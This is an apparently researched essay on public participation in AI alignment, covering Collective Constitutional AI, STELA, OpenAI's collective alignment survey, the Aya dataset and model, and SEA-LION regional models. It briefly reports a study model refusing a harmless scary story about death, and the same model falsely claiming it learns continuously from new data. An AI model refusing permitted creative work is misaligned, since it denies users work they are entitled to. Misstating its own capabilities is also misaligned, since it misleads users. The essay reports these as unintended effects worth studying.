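The published analysis does not show whether particular communities objected to the rules that passed. Huang and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, because of the risk to privacy and their reluctance to claim to speak for any group. Those are good reasons, but comparing groups is the most direct way to find out whether the majority overruled a minority.

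Selecting for consensus also limits how much a developer learns. Participants disagreed about two statements, one that a model should put the common good before individual rights and one that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The researchers left out both, so the constitution contains no guidance on that conflict. Developers could often have guessed the rules that passed, and about half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlap. The other half is more informative and includes a stronger emphasis on objectivity and on showing all sides of a question, as well as more principles that describe what a model should do instead of what it should avoid.

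Each community could write its own constitution, so that outsiders couldn't outvote it. The developer would then have to know which users belong to which community, which brings back the risk of stereotyping. The majority within a community could also still outvote its minorities.

### What the new rules changed

To test the effect of the public's principles, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The Standard model used Anthropic's constitution and the Public model used the new one. Both had the same pre-training data, helpfulness ratings, prompts, settings and random seed. They were about equally capable. The Public model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, and the Standard model scored 72.4% and 85.2%.

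The models differed most clearly in social bias. The BBQ benchmark uses questions about people that can't be answered from the information given, and measures how often a model answers with a stereotype. The Public model showed less bias than the Standard model on all nine dimensions tested, especially disability, which Huang and colleagues suggest may reflect the principle about accessibility. The unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information, so part of the improvement might come from a greater tendency to withhold judgement.

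The Public model's answers to survey questions were 2–3 percentage points less representative of American opinion than the Standard model's, for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe this is because the Public model declined to give political opinions more often, probably because of the principles on impartiality. If they are right, following the public's rules made the model's answers less like the public's, so a match with people's opinions is a poor measure of whether a model follows their rules.

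Human raters found little difference in helpfulness. In their other comparison, the Standard model scored 22 points higher, but it is unclear which model they thought safer, because the paper's text describes the score as harmlessness and its table labels it harmfulness. The gap is small either way, since a 22-point lead on this scale means winning about 53% of comparisons.

Participants probably did not intend some of the effects. One principle given to the judge was "Choose the response that is least scary", and the Public model refused to write a scary story about death, while the Standard model wrote one. Another principle favoured responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model answered that it learns continuously from new data, which was untrue and conflicted with several principles about honesty. These examples show how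 easily people can agree on a principle without picturing the cases to which a model will apply it. They do not show how often such effects occur, because the researchers wrote their test prompts to bring out differences between the models.

The experiment is better evidence about these two documents than about public participation. Anthropic's constitution repeats some ideas ("harmless" appears six times), while the researchers removed repetition from the public's constitution. The difference in bias could come from the repetition, from the more positive wording or from particular principles. A developer could also have written the public's constitution without consulting anyone. The researchers trained each model only once, so the experiment doesn't show how much two runs with the same constitution would differ.

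### Whether models follow their principles

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built one in *C3AI* and used it on a small Llama model that they had trained on the 58 principles in Anthropic's constitution. They gave 300 prompts to this model and to a baseline without that training. Another copy of Llama then judged which of the two responses better fitted each principle.

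The trained model won only 45.5% of comparisons on average across all the principles. It won 62.7% for the principle against being threatening or aggressive, but 28.7% for the one on universal equality and 25.7% for the one on being friendly. For the four principles about non-Western and less wealthy cultures, it won between 55.7% and 58.0%, so it could apparently follow them to some extent. The public's constitution has no counterpart to these four principles.

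Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow specific prohibitions more easily than abstract goals. More than half of the principles in the public's constitution describe desirable behaviour, so a model might follow many of them poorly. The result is tentative because both the trained model and the judge were small, and the researchers used simplified training that left out the step in which the model revises its answers. They also trained and tested the model on prompts from a harmlessness dataset, and a model that has learned to be cautious with those prompts may well seem unfriendly.

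In another test, Kyrychenko and colleagues measured how well principles describe people's preferences. Llama used one of 185 principles at a time to choose between pairs of responses in 1,800 conversations, some of them from PRISM, for which people's choices were available. Its choices matched theirs 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. An instruction to choose the better answer was among the most successful principles on the helpfulness data, with a 68.5% match. Positively worded principles had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices than negatively worded ones. Developers may therefore face a trade-off, because the kind of rule that best captures what people want seems to be the kind that models follow least reliably.

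### Public goals and expert rules

Vague principles also leave much of the decision to the AI judge that applies them. One principle in the public's constitution asks for the response with "the most good qualities", so the AI judge has to supply nearly all of the values itself. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models to judges in court, who also have to apply general language to cases nobody foresaw. When rules and precedents leave several answers open, a judge chooses between them by weighing things like justice or policy. Caputo asks whose values should guide that choice. For an underserved population, the worry is that the values will be those of better-represented groups.

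In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) also criticize vague principles, but they don't think the public should write precise rules either. Someone without medical knowledge may want a user in a crisis to survive, yet support a rule that makes survival less likely. Two people with the same goal may also disagree about a rule only because they expect different consequences. The researchers therefore asked the public for goals and had experts write the rules.

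They tested this on three kinds of request about mental health, using about 600 participants representative of the American public:

1. About 300 people discussed what the model should achieve or avoid, and GPT-4 turned the most widely supported statements into draft goals.
2. Seven mental health experts refined the drafts.
3. Another 300 or so people voted on the refined goals. A goal needed support from more than 75% of all voters and more than 66% of the least supportive demographic group.
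4. The experts wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of request and judged whether each rule would help to achieve the goals.
5. GPT-4o scored responses by how well they followed the rules.

Between 96% and 98% of participants supported the resulting sets of goals, as did at least 92% of every group, including those defined by ethnicity, religion, education and political party. Unlike the opinion groups in Collective Constitutional AI, these groups don't depend on a clustering algorithm detecting that a community votes differently. But the researchers have to define these groups in advance, and a community that makes up 3% of the population would contribute about nine voters to a poll of 300, too few for a reliable estimate.

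GPT-4o's scores agreed closely with expert assessments of 65 responses (correlation 0.84). The researchers did not train a model on them, so the study tested only a way of measuring behaviour.

Near-unanimous support for a goal removes little uncertainty if almost everyone would have predicted it. Most of the difficult choices come later, when experts decide what will achieve the goal. Leaving those choices to experts is sensible for a drug interaction, but less so for grief or family conflict, where communities may disagree about what counts as recovery and whether a relative or religious leader should be involved. An expert who doesn't know the community could write a rule that defeats a goal its members support. Choosing experts from the community would help, though seven people can't cover many communities.

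### Discussion among marginalised groups

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) directly consulted groups that AI systems have served badly. For *STELA*, they held eight video discussions with 44 people in the United States between December 2022 and March 2023. Each discussion included members of only one group: women, African Americans, Latino people or Southeast Asians. Participants received $150 each.

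The researchers showed participants conversations between a user and a chatbot instead of asking them for rules. Specialists in harmful speech had listed themes relevant to each group. A language model generated conversations on these themes, and the researchers picked ambiguous ones. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed their reasons with a moderator and rated the replies again. Two researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

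In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that they no longer count as underprivileged because they have worked in the industry for five years. A participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't judge this and referred the person to someone who could. Others worried that bad advice would discourage people from continuing their education. Comments like these from several groups led to a rule against assuming things about users that they haven't stated. A vote on short statements would probably not have revealed this reasoning or the harm participants feared.

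The researchers sorted the 38 rules into categories and compared them with rules that developers had written for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table covers six of the ten categories and gives the share of each set's rules in each one. A rule could count in more than one category.

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
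| Honest | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |

Relatively few of the rules concern harm, even though the researchers had chosen conversations about harmful speech. Participants wanted evidence, context and practical help as well as protection from insults. Nobody raised the risks of advanced AI to humanity, which several of Claude's rules address, but the conversations gave them little reason to.

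The participants in Collective Constitutional AI also put more emphasis on impartiality than developers had, which suggests that many Americans want it, though they may not all mean the same thing by it. Under the public's constitution, an AI should give balanced information on all sides of a question, while African American, Latino and Southeast Asian participants in STELA objected to a chatbot that treated one culture as the norm. Both groups could support a statement that AI should be unbiased, but a developer could still be unsure how a chatbot should answer a question about marriage customs, for example.

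*CALMA* (2025) points out that STELA's rules came from dialogues that researchers had selected, on themes they had set in advance. In each group's first discussion, the moderator asked what was missing, and the researchers added those themes to the second, which partly made up for this. The 44 participants were too few to show how common a view is, and they did not vote on the final rules. They all lived in the United States and spoke fluent English, so the 12 Southeast Asian participants can't represent people in Southeast Asia. The project produced rules and a method for writing them, but did not train a model.

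### Consultations in many countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people on the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. They lived in 19 countries, including India, Kenya, Mexico and South Africa, though about a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

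Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. A model had written three of the responses to reflect different opinions, a method similar to the one Zhang and colleagues used for Community Alignment. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

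The 80% agreement is hard to interpret as public approval of the document. OpenAI notes that GPT-5's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Model Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training. The figure is also an average over a sample with a large share of Americans. If the other participants were spread evenly over the other 18 countries, each country would have about 37 people, and an estimate from 37 randomly chosen people is typically off by about eight percentage points.

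Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI staff reviewed them. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content, declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and deferred a change that would allow erotica for adults. OpenAI explains that participants judged single responses without having to consider wider effects such as targeted political persuasion on a large scale. That is a fair reason not to adopt every majority preference. However, the company did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, or give them a chance to reconsider in the light of those risks. (Whether a developer should be free to decline is a question about control over the results.)

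This process has the same weakness as the vote in Collective Constitutional AI, because OpenAI looked for preferences that were common across the whole sample. If Kenyan participants consistently wanted something that others did not, the process was unlikely to produce a rule about it. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements between participants can reveal cultural divides that no single default will satisfy, but it left them for future research.

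The Collective Intelligence Project has since reached many more people through its Global Dialogues, which gather views on AI in general rather than on one company's rules. *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of 2025, reports six rounds with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. The organisers combine quota-like sampling with translation and AI-assisted discussion, so that people consider trade-offs and other views before answering. If participants were spread evenly, each round would still include only about 24 people per country, enough to detect a very large difference between two countries but not to describe a minority within one.

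The organisers say that institutions use the results to inform policy, evaluation and deployment. The results are less directly connected to a model's behaviour than in Collective Constitutional AI, where people's votes determined the text used in training. But the data is open, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*, so any developer or government can look for differences that the organisers did not examine.

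Communities with little experience of AI would need a different process from any of these. Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching about what the systems can and can't do, more time for discussion, and adapting the language and presentation to local norms. They also suggest showing people examples of model behaviour, which would have let their own participants see how a rule against scary responses affects a request for a ghost story. People who have never thought about how AI should behave may still know what is wrong with a piece of health advice, so they don't have to start by drafting rules. In *Samiksha*, a project described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), community members and specialists worked together on the criteria for judging health chatbots.

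## Instruction data written by speakers of many languages

Speakers can also show a model what a good answer looks like by writing one. Someone who writes both the request and the answer is not limited to the replies a model generates, as PRISM's raters were, and doesn't have to turn a judgment about one case into a general rule. The research arm of the AI company Cohere organised the Aya project to collect such data in many languages, and published the results in February 2024.

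### How volunteers built the dataset

Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, describe a website that anyone fluent in a language could join, whether or not they knew anything about AI. It worked on phones, which 46% of users relied on, so it was open to people whom PRISM's site excluded. The organisers first required an account with the chat service Discord, then added Google accounts after learning that people in some countries couldn't get Discord or rarely used it. The work had four stages:

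1. Volunteers wrote original pairs of requests and answers. The organisers encouraged them to reflect their own language, culture, literature, history and region.
2. Volunteers re-annotated existing pairs, which means that they corrected or enriched them. Some pairs came from other volunteers and some from public datasets, including about a million pairs that the organisers had machine-translated.
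3. Volunteers reviewed each other's work and gave pairs a thumbs up or down. Their ratings fed into a quality score on a public leaderboard.
4. The organisers kept the original pairs and every edit that changed at least five characters, but dropped languages with fewer than 50 contributions.

The resulting dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, 31 of which have little other data. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of the pairs from scratch. Another 43,641 are edited versions of those originals. The dataset keeps both versions, so it has only about 160,000 distinct pairs. The remaining 21,629 are corrected items from older datasets.

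This dataset is easy to confuse with the much larger Aya Collection, which has 513 million pairs in 114 languages. For one part of the collection, speakers wrote templates, and a program used them to turn 44 existing datasets into requests and answers. For example, a single template could turn thousands of news articles into requests for a headline. For the other part, a translation model translated 19 datasets into 101 languages. The collection has about 2,500 pairs for every one that a volunteer wrote or edited. Speakers at least chose the wording of the templates, but they did not supply the content of the translated pairs.

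### Who wrote it

The site had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, including 346 in India and only one each in Afghanistan and Tajikistan. Men made up 68.1% of users, and more than two-thirds of users were between 18 and 35. Other online projects reach much the same people.

The spread across languages is more encouraging, and shows that volunteers can reverse some of the imbalance on the web. The organisers first aimed for 101 languages, of which 42 are European and only 14 are African. Yet Africa accounted for 27.4% of contributions and Asia for 58.8%, while Europe, Latin America and everywhere else made up the other 13.8%. Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, has the most pairs, with 14,597.

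But which underserved populations benefit depends a lot on circumstance. Kurdish has only 79 pairs. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started well but withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar. Singh and colleagues suggest that participation may also depend on people's free time, their feelings about sharing data, and whether they think current technology serves their language badly.

The number of pairs is also a poor guide to how many people wrote them. The median language had 15 contributors. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote all the pairs, and Zulu and Sindhi had one contributor each. For questions about values, the effective sample size in these languages is very small.

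Peer review can't correct for this, because it requires peers who know the language. One person wrote all the Zulu pairs, and nobody else edited them. An active contributor's mistakes can also affect many pairs. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic without understanding the format, using the start of a text as the request and its continuation as the answer. Other Arabic speakers might notice and fix this, but a language's only contributor would probably repeat the mistake in every pair.

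Even when a language has many contributors, its data may represent only some of its speakers. Singh and colleagues warn that the French pairs might include a lot about France's history, food and songs, but little about French-speaking communities in Québec, Togo or Senegal. Malay is one of the largest Southeast Asian languages in the dataset, but nobody contributed pairs in the regional dialects spoken in some Malaysian states.

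### Fluency, local knowledge and norms

A model can learn three things from a speaker's answer: how to write the language, facts about the place and its people, and what those people think one should do, though only the last is about values.

One Malay contributor asked what nasi lemak is. The answer was that it is a traditional Malay dish of rice cooked in coconut milk, sometimes with pandan leaves, eaten throughout Malaysia and in Singapore, Brunei and parts of Indonesia. A model can learn natural Malay and an accurate fact from this pair, but it will not learn how bluntly to tell a Malay user with diabetes to eat less of the dish.

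A question about how the Igbo people of Nigeria celebrate the new yam festival comes closer to values. According to the answer, the festival marks the end of the farming season and begins with thanksgiving, followed by feasting and music, and sharing the new yams strengthens people's ties to one another. The writer clearly sees gratitude and community as the festival's purpose. But the answer gives no guidance if an Igbo user asks whether a Christian should take part, or whether it is disrespectful to stay in Lagos and work. Igbo speakers may well disagree about both questions.

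Singh and colleagues print seven examples, six of which ask for information, such as the capital of a Brazilian state or the number of nests in an Iranian pigeon tower. The seventh asks for a poem of praise in Arabic. The reply expresses a value, since it begins by calling it ugly to praise even kings, let alone scoundrels, but a model can't learn from it how many Arabic speakers agree, or even whether the contributor does. Seven examples are too few to characterise the whole dataset, but volunteers who want to represent their culture will write more about dishes, festivals and buildings than about family quarrels.

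Some norms do enter the data through the form of the answers. Yoruba, Javanese, Persian and many other languages require a writer to choose how formally to address someone. The organisers left this choice to each contributor, who could follow the habits of their own community. When in doubt, they asked contributors to imagine the voice they would expect from a language model. The contributors' choices are therefore direct evidence of how some speakers want a machine to address them, which a translation from English can't provide.

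Other features of the data reflect what the organisers wanted. Halfway through the project, they introduced the quality score and urged volunteers to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers became longer, and edits lengthened them by 25% on average. A developer who inferred from this dataset that the contributors' communities prefer long answers would partly be measuring the effect of the guidelines.

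A fluent answer is weak evidence that a model reflects its user's values, because models can become fluent without learning those values. Suppose a model that has learned a community's norms writes fluently 95% of the time, and one that hasn't writes fluently 90% of the time. If both kinds of model are equally likely beforehand, a fluent answer raises the probability that the model has learned the norms from 50% to about 51%.

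Fluency can make mistakes about values harder to notice. A user who gets an ungrammatical answer has a reason to distrust it. If training improves the model's grammar but not its knowledge of local norms, the user loses that warning and still gets the wrong advice.

### How much speakers' writing influenced the Aya model

Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, used the data to train a model for 101 languages. They started from mT5, an older model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), because no stronger open model covered so many languages. They trained on 25 million of about 203 million examples, drawing a fixed share from each source. They compared three mixtures, two of which appear below.

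| Source | Origin of the content | Final model | Variant with more human-written data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya Dataset | Volunteers | 10% | 25% |
| Aya translations | Existing datasets, machine-translated | 47.5% | 30% |
| ShareGPT-Command | People's English requests with answers from Cohere's Command model, machine-translated | 22.5% | 15% |
| xP3x | Existing datasets, put into templates | 15% | 20% |
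| Aya templates | Existing datasets, put into speakers' templates | 1.5% | 4% |
| Data Provenance Collection | Other public datasets | 3.5% | 6% |

Machine translation therefore supplied 70% of the final mixture and volunteers supplied 10%. Even 10% was a large share for such a small dataset, and each volunteer-written pair was used about 12 times in training. But if all the volunteers' pairs had an equal chance of selection, the 79 Kurdish pairs would account for only about 1,000 of the 25 million training examples.

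Within the translated material, Üstün and colleagues gave extra weight to Dolly, a set of 15,000 requests and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. The model's answers in Igbo may therefore reflect these employees' ideas of a suitable reply more than those of the Igbo volunteers.

Raising the volunteers' share to 25% did not help. Üstün and colleagues report that this variant usually had the lowest average performance, probably because the model saw each pair more than 30 times and began to memorise it. But most of the published differences are small. The variant matched the final model's average of 73.9% on a group of reasoning and comprehension tasks, and did slightly better at summarising and answering questions. It fell clearly behind only when translating into English, where it scored 25.1 against the final model's 29.1.

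None of these tests measures values, so they can't show whether more writing by speakers would have made the model better at judging what its users want. Üstün and colleagues compared open-ended answers from the final model with those from a third variant, which relied more on templates, and the final model did better. They did not include the variant with the most human-written data in that comparison. In a separate experiment with GPT-4 as the judge, adding the volunteers' pairs to the other sources improved open-ended answers.

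Professional annotators in seven languages also preferred the final Aya model, choosing its answers over those of two earlier models with the same base 77% of the time on average. That is a large improvement, but the earlier models were weak. One of them wrote answers of about 49 characters, while Aya's averaged 310. The seven languages were English, French, Spanish, Russian, Serbian, Hindi and Arabic, so the test included no language from sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia.

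The requests in the human test came from Dolly, and two reviewers had removed those that relied on particular cultural knowledge, such as a question about why Americans call their sport football when players mostly use their hands. Removing these requests makes comparisons between languages fairer, but a model could do very well on the rest without knowing anything about the norms of each language's speakers.

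Translated training data can carry norms from one language into another. When Üstün and colleagues instructed the model to refuse harmful requests, it often introduced itself in the user's language as a model "trained by Cohere". They concluded that it had learned to refuse from Cohere's Command model, whose English answers they had translated for the training mixture. A Hindi speaker could therefore receive a fluent Hindi refusal that followed an English-language model's standard for what is harmful. The researchers acknowledge that their later safety training, which also used requests translated from English, has the same limitation.

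### What later Aya models use

Aya's first successor, Aya 23, covered far fewer languages. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026), the team limited it to 23 after finding that adding so many languages had hurt performance. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), which tests models' vocabulary in many languages, lists the same kinds of training data for both models: templates, human annotations, synthetic data and machine translation. Aya 23 did better than the original model in the languages it kept, but it left out at least 42 of the 65 languages in which volunteers had written data.

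The next models also relied on other sources of data. Cohere attributes Aya Expanse's abilities to instruction training and to transfer between languages, which means applying what the model learned in one language to another. That description does not reveal how much speakers' writing the model used. Aya Vision answers questions about images, and its larger version is built on Aya Expanse. *Equally Fluent in Many Languages* reports that the model's developers generated synthetic annotations for English-language datasets and translated a large amount of the data into other languages.

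Salamanca, Üstün and colleagues (2026) returned to broader coverage with *Tiny Aya*, a model for 70 languages with only 3.35 billion parameters. They released a version balanced across all the languages and three regional versions, one strongest in the languages of Africa and West Asia, one in those of South Asia, and one in those of the Asia-Pacific region and Europe. For languages with little data, they had several larger models write answers, then combined and filtered the results. This method can produce far more text than volunteers could, but it has the same weakness as surveying simulated respondents.

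Independent results for Tiny Aya are less impressive than its language coverage. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared it with other models of up to 9 billion parameters. Tiny Aya's results were strongly skewed towards the languages with the most data, and it underperformed in languages with little or moderate data. Some of the other models were more than twice its size, which might explain part of the gap. But the test measured linguistic ability, which is the easiest of the three things to learn from translated or synthetic text, so there is little reason to expect better results on norms.

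A variant of Tiny Aya is even further removed from speakers' own writing. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker* describes a model that reasons in English before it answers, with training data of this kind for 44 other languages. Reasoning in English could affect its answer to a question about how to treat an ageing parent, if it leads the model towards assumptions common in English text, though it is unlikely to matter for arithmetic. Cohere Labs also offers a version that reasons in the language of the request, so researchers could compare the two on questions like this.

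Speakers' writing was already a small part of the first Aya model's training. For later models, developers describe methods such as translation, synthetic annotation and combining other models' answers, which can expand the data without new writing by speakers.

### Why translation is tempting, and what it leaves out

For many languages, developers have hardly any instruction data except translations. *BYOL* (2026) trained models in Chichewa, a language of southern Africa, and in Māori. The researchers knew of no large instruction dataset that people had written specifically for either language. The Aya Dataset had 688 human-written pairs in Chichewa, so they added about 10,200 translated from Aya's English, Italian, German, French and Spanish pairs. For Māori they had only the translations.

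Translated data can be very useful when a model barely knows a language. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) trained Phi-4-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on different kinds of instruction data and scored its answers from 0 to 1 by how much wording they shared with reference answers. In Scottish Gaelic, the model scored 0.066 without extra training, 0.155 with directly translated data, and 0.203 with localised data, which adapts the content for the language while preserving the task.

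That is a large gain, but it is weak evidence of what Gaelic speakers value, because the researchers measured it with the Aya project's own test suite, in which the Gaelic requests are machine-translated and free of cultural references. Localised data may also keep the original answer's assumptions about what is polite, healthy or fair, even when it replaces an unfamiliar holiday or food with a local one.

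Translation also introduces mistakes that a speaker would not make. Singh and colleagues give the example of the question of which is a species of fish, "bleak" or "weary". A translation model turned the two options into Spanish words for "discouraged" and "tired", so the question made no sense. Üstün and colleagues suspect that translation errors in the training data caused much of the Aya model's odd wording and grammar.

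Better translation would fix errors like these but would not supply missing opinions. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to pre-training, with a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text translated across 36 languages. The text is "multi-parallel", meaning that the languages share the same documents. Training on it would give a model far more text in each language. However, even perfect translations of an article into 36 languages contain only one author's view and no information about how the 36 populations differ.

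Translating instruction pairs is a sensible way to improve fluency in a language, as long as developers don't count the translated pairs as evidence about the people who speak it. Of the nearly 11,000 instruction pairs in Chichewa, for example, only 6% came from Chichewa speakers.

### Regional communities and collections of norms

Aya's organisers recruited worldwide and started with the languages an existing model already covered, while Masakhane, a grassroots research community, started with African languages. Singh and colleagues describe a participatory project that created translation data for 30 underrepresented African languages, and Üstün and colleagues also credit Masakhane with work on question answering and on recognising names of people and places in text. SEACrowd plays a similar role in Southeast Asia. NusaCrowd, a related effort, converted 137 text, speech and image datasets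 in 19 local languages of Indonesia to a common format.

Regional communities are better placed to notice a missing language or an unnatural sentence, and can keep working on the same problem after a global project ends. But most of these datasets are about language itself. Recognising the name of a Nigerian town makes a model more useful to Nigerians, but gives it no information about what they consider right. The datasets can also draw on narrow sources. Singh and colleagues note that for many African languages, news articles are easier to find online than other kinds of text, so a model may learn journalistic writing without learning how families talk.

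The indirect benefit for learning about people's values could be larger, because good translation and speech recognition would let researchers consult people who can't take part in an English survey or who don't write their own language.

CultureBank, a 2024 dataset, concerns norms more directly. It draws on TikTok and Reddit comments describing cultural behaviour, which language models turned into structured entries. An entry can record the group, the situation, what people do in it, and how far commenters agree. An entry on the new yam festival might record who eats first and whether people dispute this, while a single Aya answer about the festival doesn't show whether people disagree.

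Agreement among commenters is still a poor estimate of agreement in a population. TikTok and Reddit users are self-selected, and some describe cultures they know only as visitors. People are more likely to comment on customs that surprise them than on ordinary ones. Even if everyone agrees that a custom is common, they may disapprove of it, and a model that treats the entry as advice would mistake prevalence for approval. The commenters did not write for a dataset and had no say over its contents, so CultureBank is not participatory data.

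Aya's approach could produce better evidence about norms if organisers asked several speakers to answer the same difficult question without seeing each other's answers. The question of whether a Christian should join the yam festival might get 12 answers in favour and eight against, each with reasons. Aya has about 3,100 pairs per language on average, so a similar amount of writing could cover about 150 questions with 20 answers each. Finding 20 people would be harder, since half of Aya's languages had 15 contributors or fewer.

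## Language models built for a region

A regional model is a language model built or adapted for the languages and circumstances of one part of the world. Its developers choose the text it learns from, the languages it covers and the answers it imitates, so they could give an underserved population far more weight than Aya's volunteers had in Cohere's model. But most developers start with a model already trained by a large company, and much of what they add also comes from other models.

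### SEA-LION up to version 4

AI Singapore released the first SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) model in December 2023. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025), Alibaba's SeaLLM appeared within days and covered a similar set of languages, including Burmese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese.

AI Singapore adapted Meta's Llama 3 to make version 2 of SEA-LION. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) reports that this version had an accuracy of 51.6% on local exam questions in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. Llama 3.1, a general model of the same size, scored 52.3%, and Google's Gemma 2, only slightly larger, scored 62.4%. Regional training had not given SEA-LION a lead over general models, even on local questions.

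*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how version 3 of the SEA-LION models started from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 and then underwent continued pre-training, which is further training on a large body of new text. Of the 200 billion tokens used, 55% were in Southeast Asian languages, 25% were English and 20% were computer code. The English and code were included partly to preserve what the models had already learned.

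The developers then trained the models on about 17 million instruction pairs. Of these, 9.5 million were mostly in English and covered reasoning, mathematics and code. Of the other 7.3 million, 5 million were in Southeast Asian languages and had been generated by Gemma and Qwen models, and the rest were in English. Ng and colleagues also mention examples handwritten by people from the region, but there can't have been many, because the other categories account for almost all the pairs. Finally, the developers merged the trained models with other models by combining their weights into one set.

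Version 3 scored much higher than its starting models on *SEA-HELM* (2025), AI Singapore's own suite of language, culture and safety tests. The Llama version scored 61.8, compared with 41.5 for the original, and the Gemma version scored 69.4, compared with 55.3. But continued pre-training on regional text raised the average by only 6 to 7 points, while the next stage, which was almost entirely in English and included mathematics, raised it by 7 to 8. The scores therefore reflect a lot besides knowledge of Southeast Asia.

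For version 4, AI Singapore used newer starting models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

### How AI Singapore built version 4.8

Version 4.8, from September 2026, starts from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. Each uses only about a tenth of its parameters for any one token, which makes it cheaper to run than its size suggests. The training had four parts:

1. **Continued pre-training.** The smaller model trained on 150 billion tokens and the larger one on 33.5 billion. Instead of relying mainly on ordinary web text, the developers emphasised questions and answers, worked reasoning, code, and sentences paired with their translations. Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil and Vietnamese had the most weight. Khmer and Lao appeared only in sentence pairs with English.
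2. **Supervised examples.** The model learned to imitate prepared answers to requests in English and the main regional languages, in equal proportions.
3. **Distillation.** The model wrote its own responses to the same requests, and a stronger NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored them token by token. The smaller model then adjusted its weights towards what the stronger one would have written.
4. **Merging.** The developers combined the result with NVIDIA's own finished models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning at the smaller size and Nemotron 3 Super at the larger.

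The supervised training and the distillation ran together, and a single version of the model supplied the responses for about 3,000 simulated agents at once.

In older forms of distillation, the stronger model (the teacher) writes the answers and the weaker one (the student) copies them. Here the student writes, so the teacher corrects the mistakes that the student actually makes. At each position in the response, training reduces a measure of how far the student's choice of next token differs from the teacher's:

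$$D = \sum_w p_S(w)\,\log\frac{p_S(w)}{p_T(w)}$$

where *p*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) and *p*<sub>T</sub>(*w*) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token *w*. Suppose a Malay speaker asks whether to take a job abroad when a parent is growing frail. A few words into its reply, the student gives a 60% chance to a word that leads towards family duty and 40% to one that leads towards personal choice. The teacher, reading the same words, gives 20% and 80%. *D* is then about 0.38, and it reaches zero only when the student also gives 20% and 80%.

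So where the two models lean towards different norms, distillation should pull the regional model towards the NVIDIA model's norms. I infer this from the method, and AI Singapore did not test it. The pull would be weak if Nemotron 3 Ultra already answers Malay speakers much as other Malay speakers would. That seems unlikely, given how uniformly secular and self-expressive Zhang and colleagues found 21 models to be in English, although some leaned less that way in other languages.

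The supervised examples could have the opposite effect if people in the region wrote them. But if they resemble the examples for version 3, other language models wrote most of them. The starting weights and the weights for the final merge also came from NVIDIA's models. The values in SEA-LION 4.8's answers may therefore come more from NVIDIA's choices, and from the text and ratings behind them, than from anyone in Southeast Asia.

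Other researchers could check this because AI Singapore released two versions of each model, the finished one and one from before the supervised training and distillation. They could ask both versions the same survey questions and see whether the answers moved away from those of real respondents.

### What version 4.8 gained in each language

AI Singapore compared the new models with NVIDIA's on an updated SEA-HELM, which adjusts scores so that random guessing earns 0. The suite now covers more languages and different tests, so these figures are not comparable with those for version 3.

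| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30B) | SEA-LION 4.8 (30B) | Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | SEA-LION 4.8 (120B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burmese | 3.23 | 3.79 | 10.61 | 4.98 | 31.35 |
| Filipino | 55.53 | 58.69 | 61.82 | 66.92 | 71.01 |
| Indonesian | 65.36 | 64.34 | 65.87 | 70.78 | 73.10 |
| Malay | 58.00 | 58.76 | 62.09 | 68.66 | 73.25 |
| Tamil | 22.50 | 17.23 | 33.14 | 21.83 | 56.35 |
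| Thai | 62.90 | 58.66 | 62.60 | 56.61 | 68.66 |
| Vietnamese | 60.72 | 60.97 | 64.86 | 55.31 | 70.36 |
| Overall | 46.89 | 46.06 | 51.57 | 49.30 | 63.44 |

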